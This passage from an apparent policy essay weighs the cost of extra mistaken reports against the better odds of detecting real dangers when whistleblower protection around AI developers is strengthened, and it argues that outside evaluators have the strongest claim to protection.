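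More protection would also bring more mistaken reports. Suppose 5,000 people know something about a developer's unreleased work, and one in 500 sends the regulator a mistaken report each year, for a total of ten. Suppose also that twenty of the 5,000 learn of a real danger, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 64 percent. If better protection doubled both rates, the regulator would receive twenty mistaken reports a year, and the chance of hearing about the real danger would rise to about 88 percent.

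A regulator whose staff can tell serious reports from mistaken ones could handle ten more mistaken reports, and confidentiality would limit the harm to the companies. The benefit would be smaller if the twenty people had all accepted the same false reassurance. LawAI writes that California's two offices still need access to the expertise to judge reports.

Evaluators have the strongest claim to new protection, and California does not protect them. They have seen test results, and the developer let them in so that someone independent would look for problems. Protecting everyone who hears something in confidence would be harder to justify, because a friend at another company may have only a rumour, and employees might stop discussing their doubts with outsiders.
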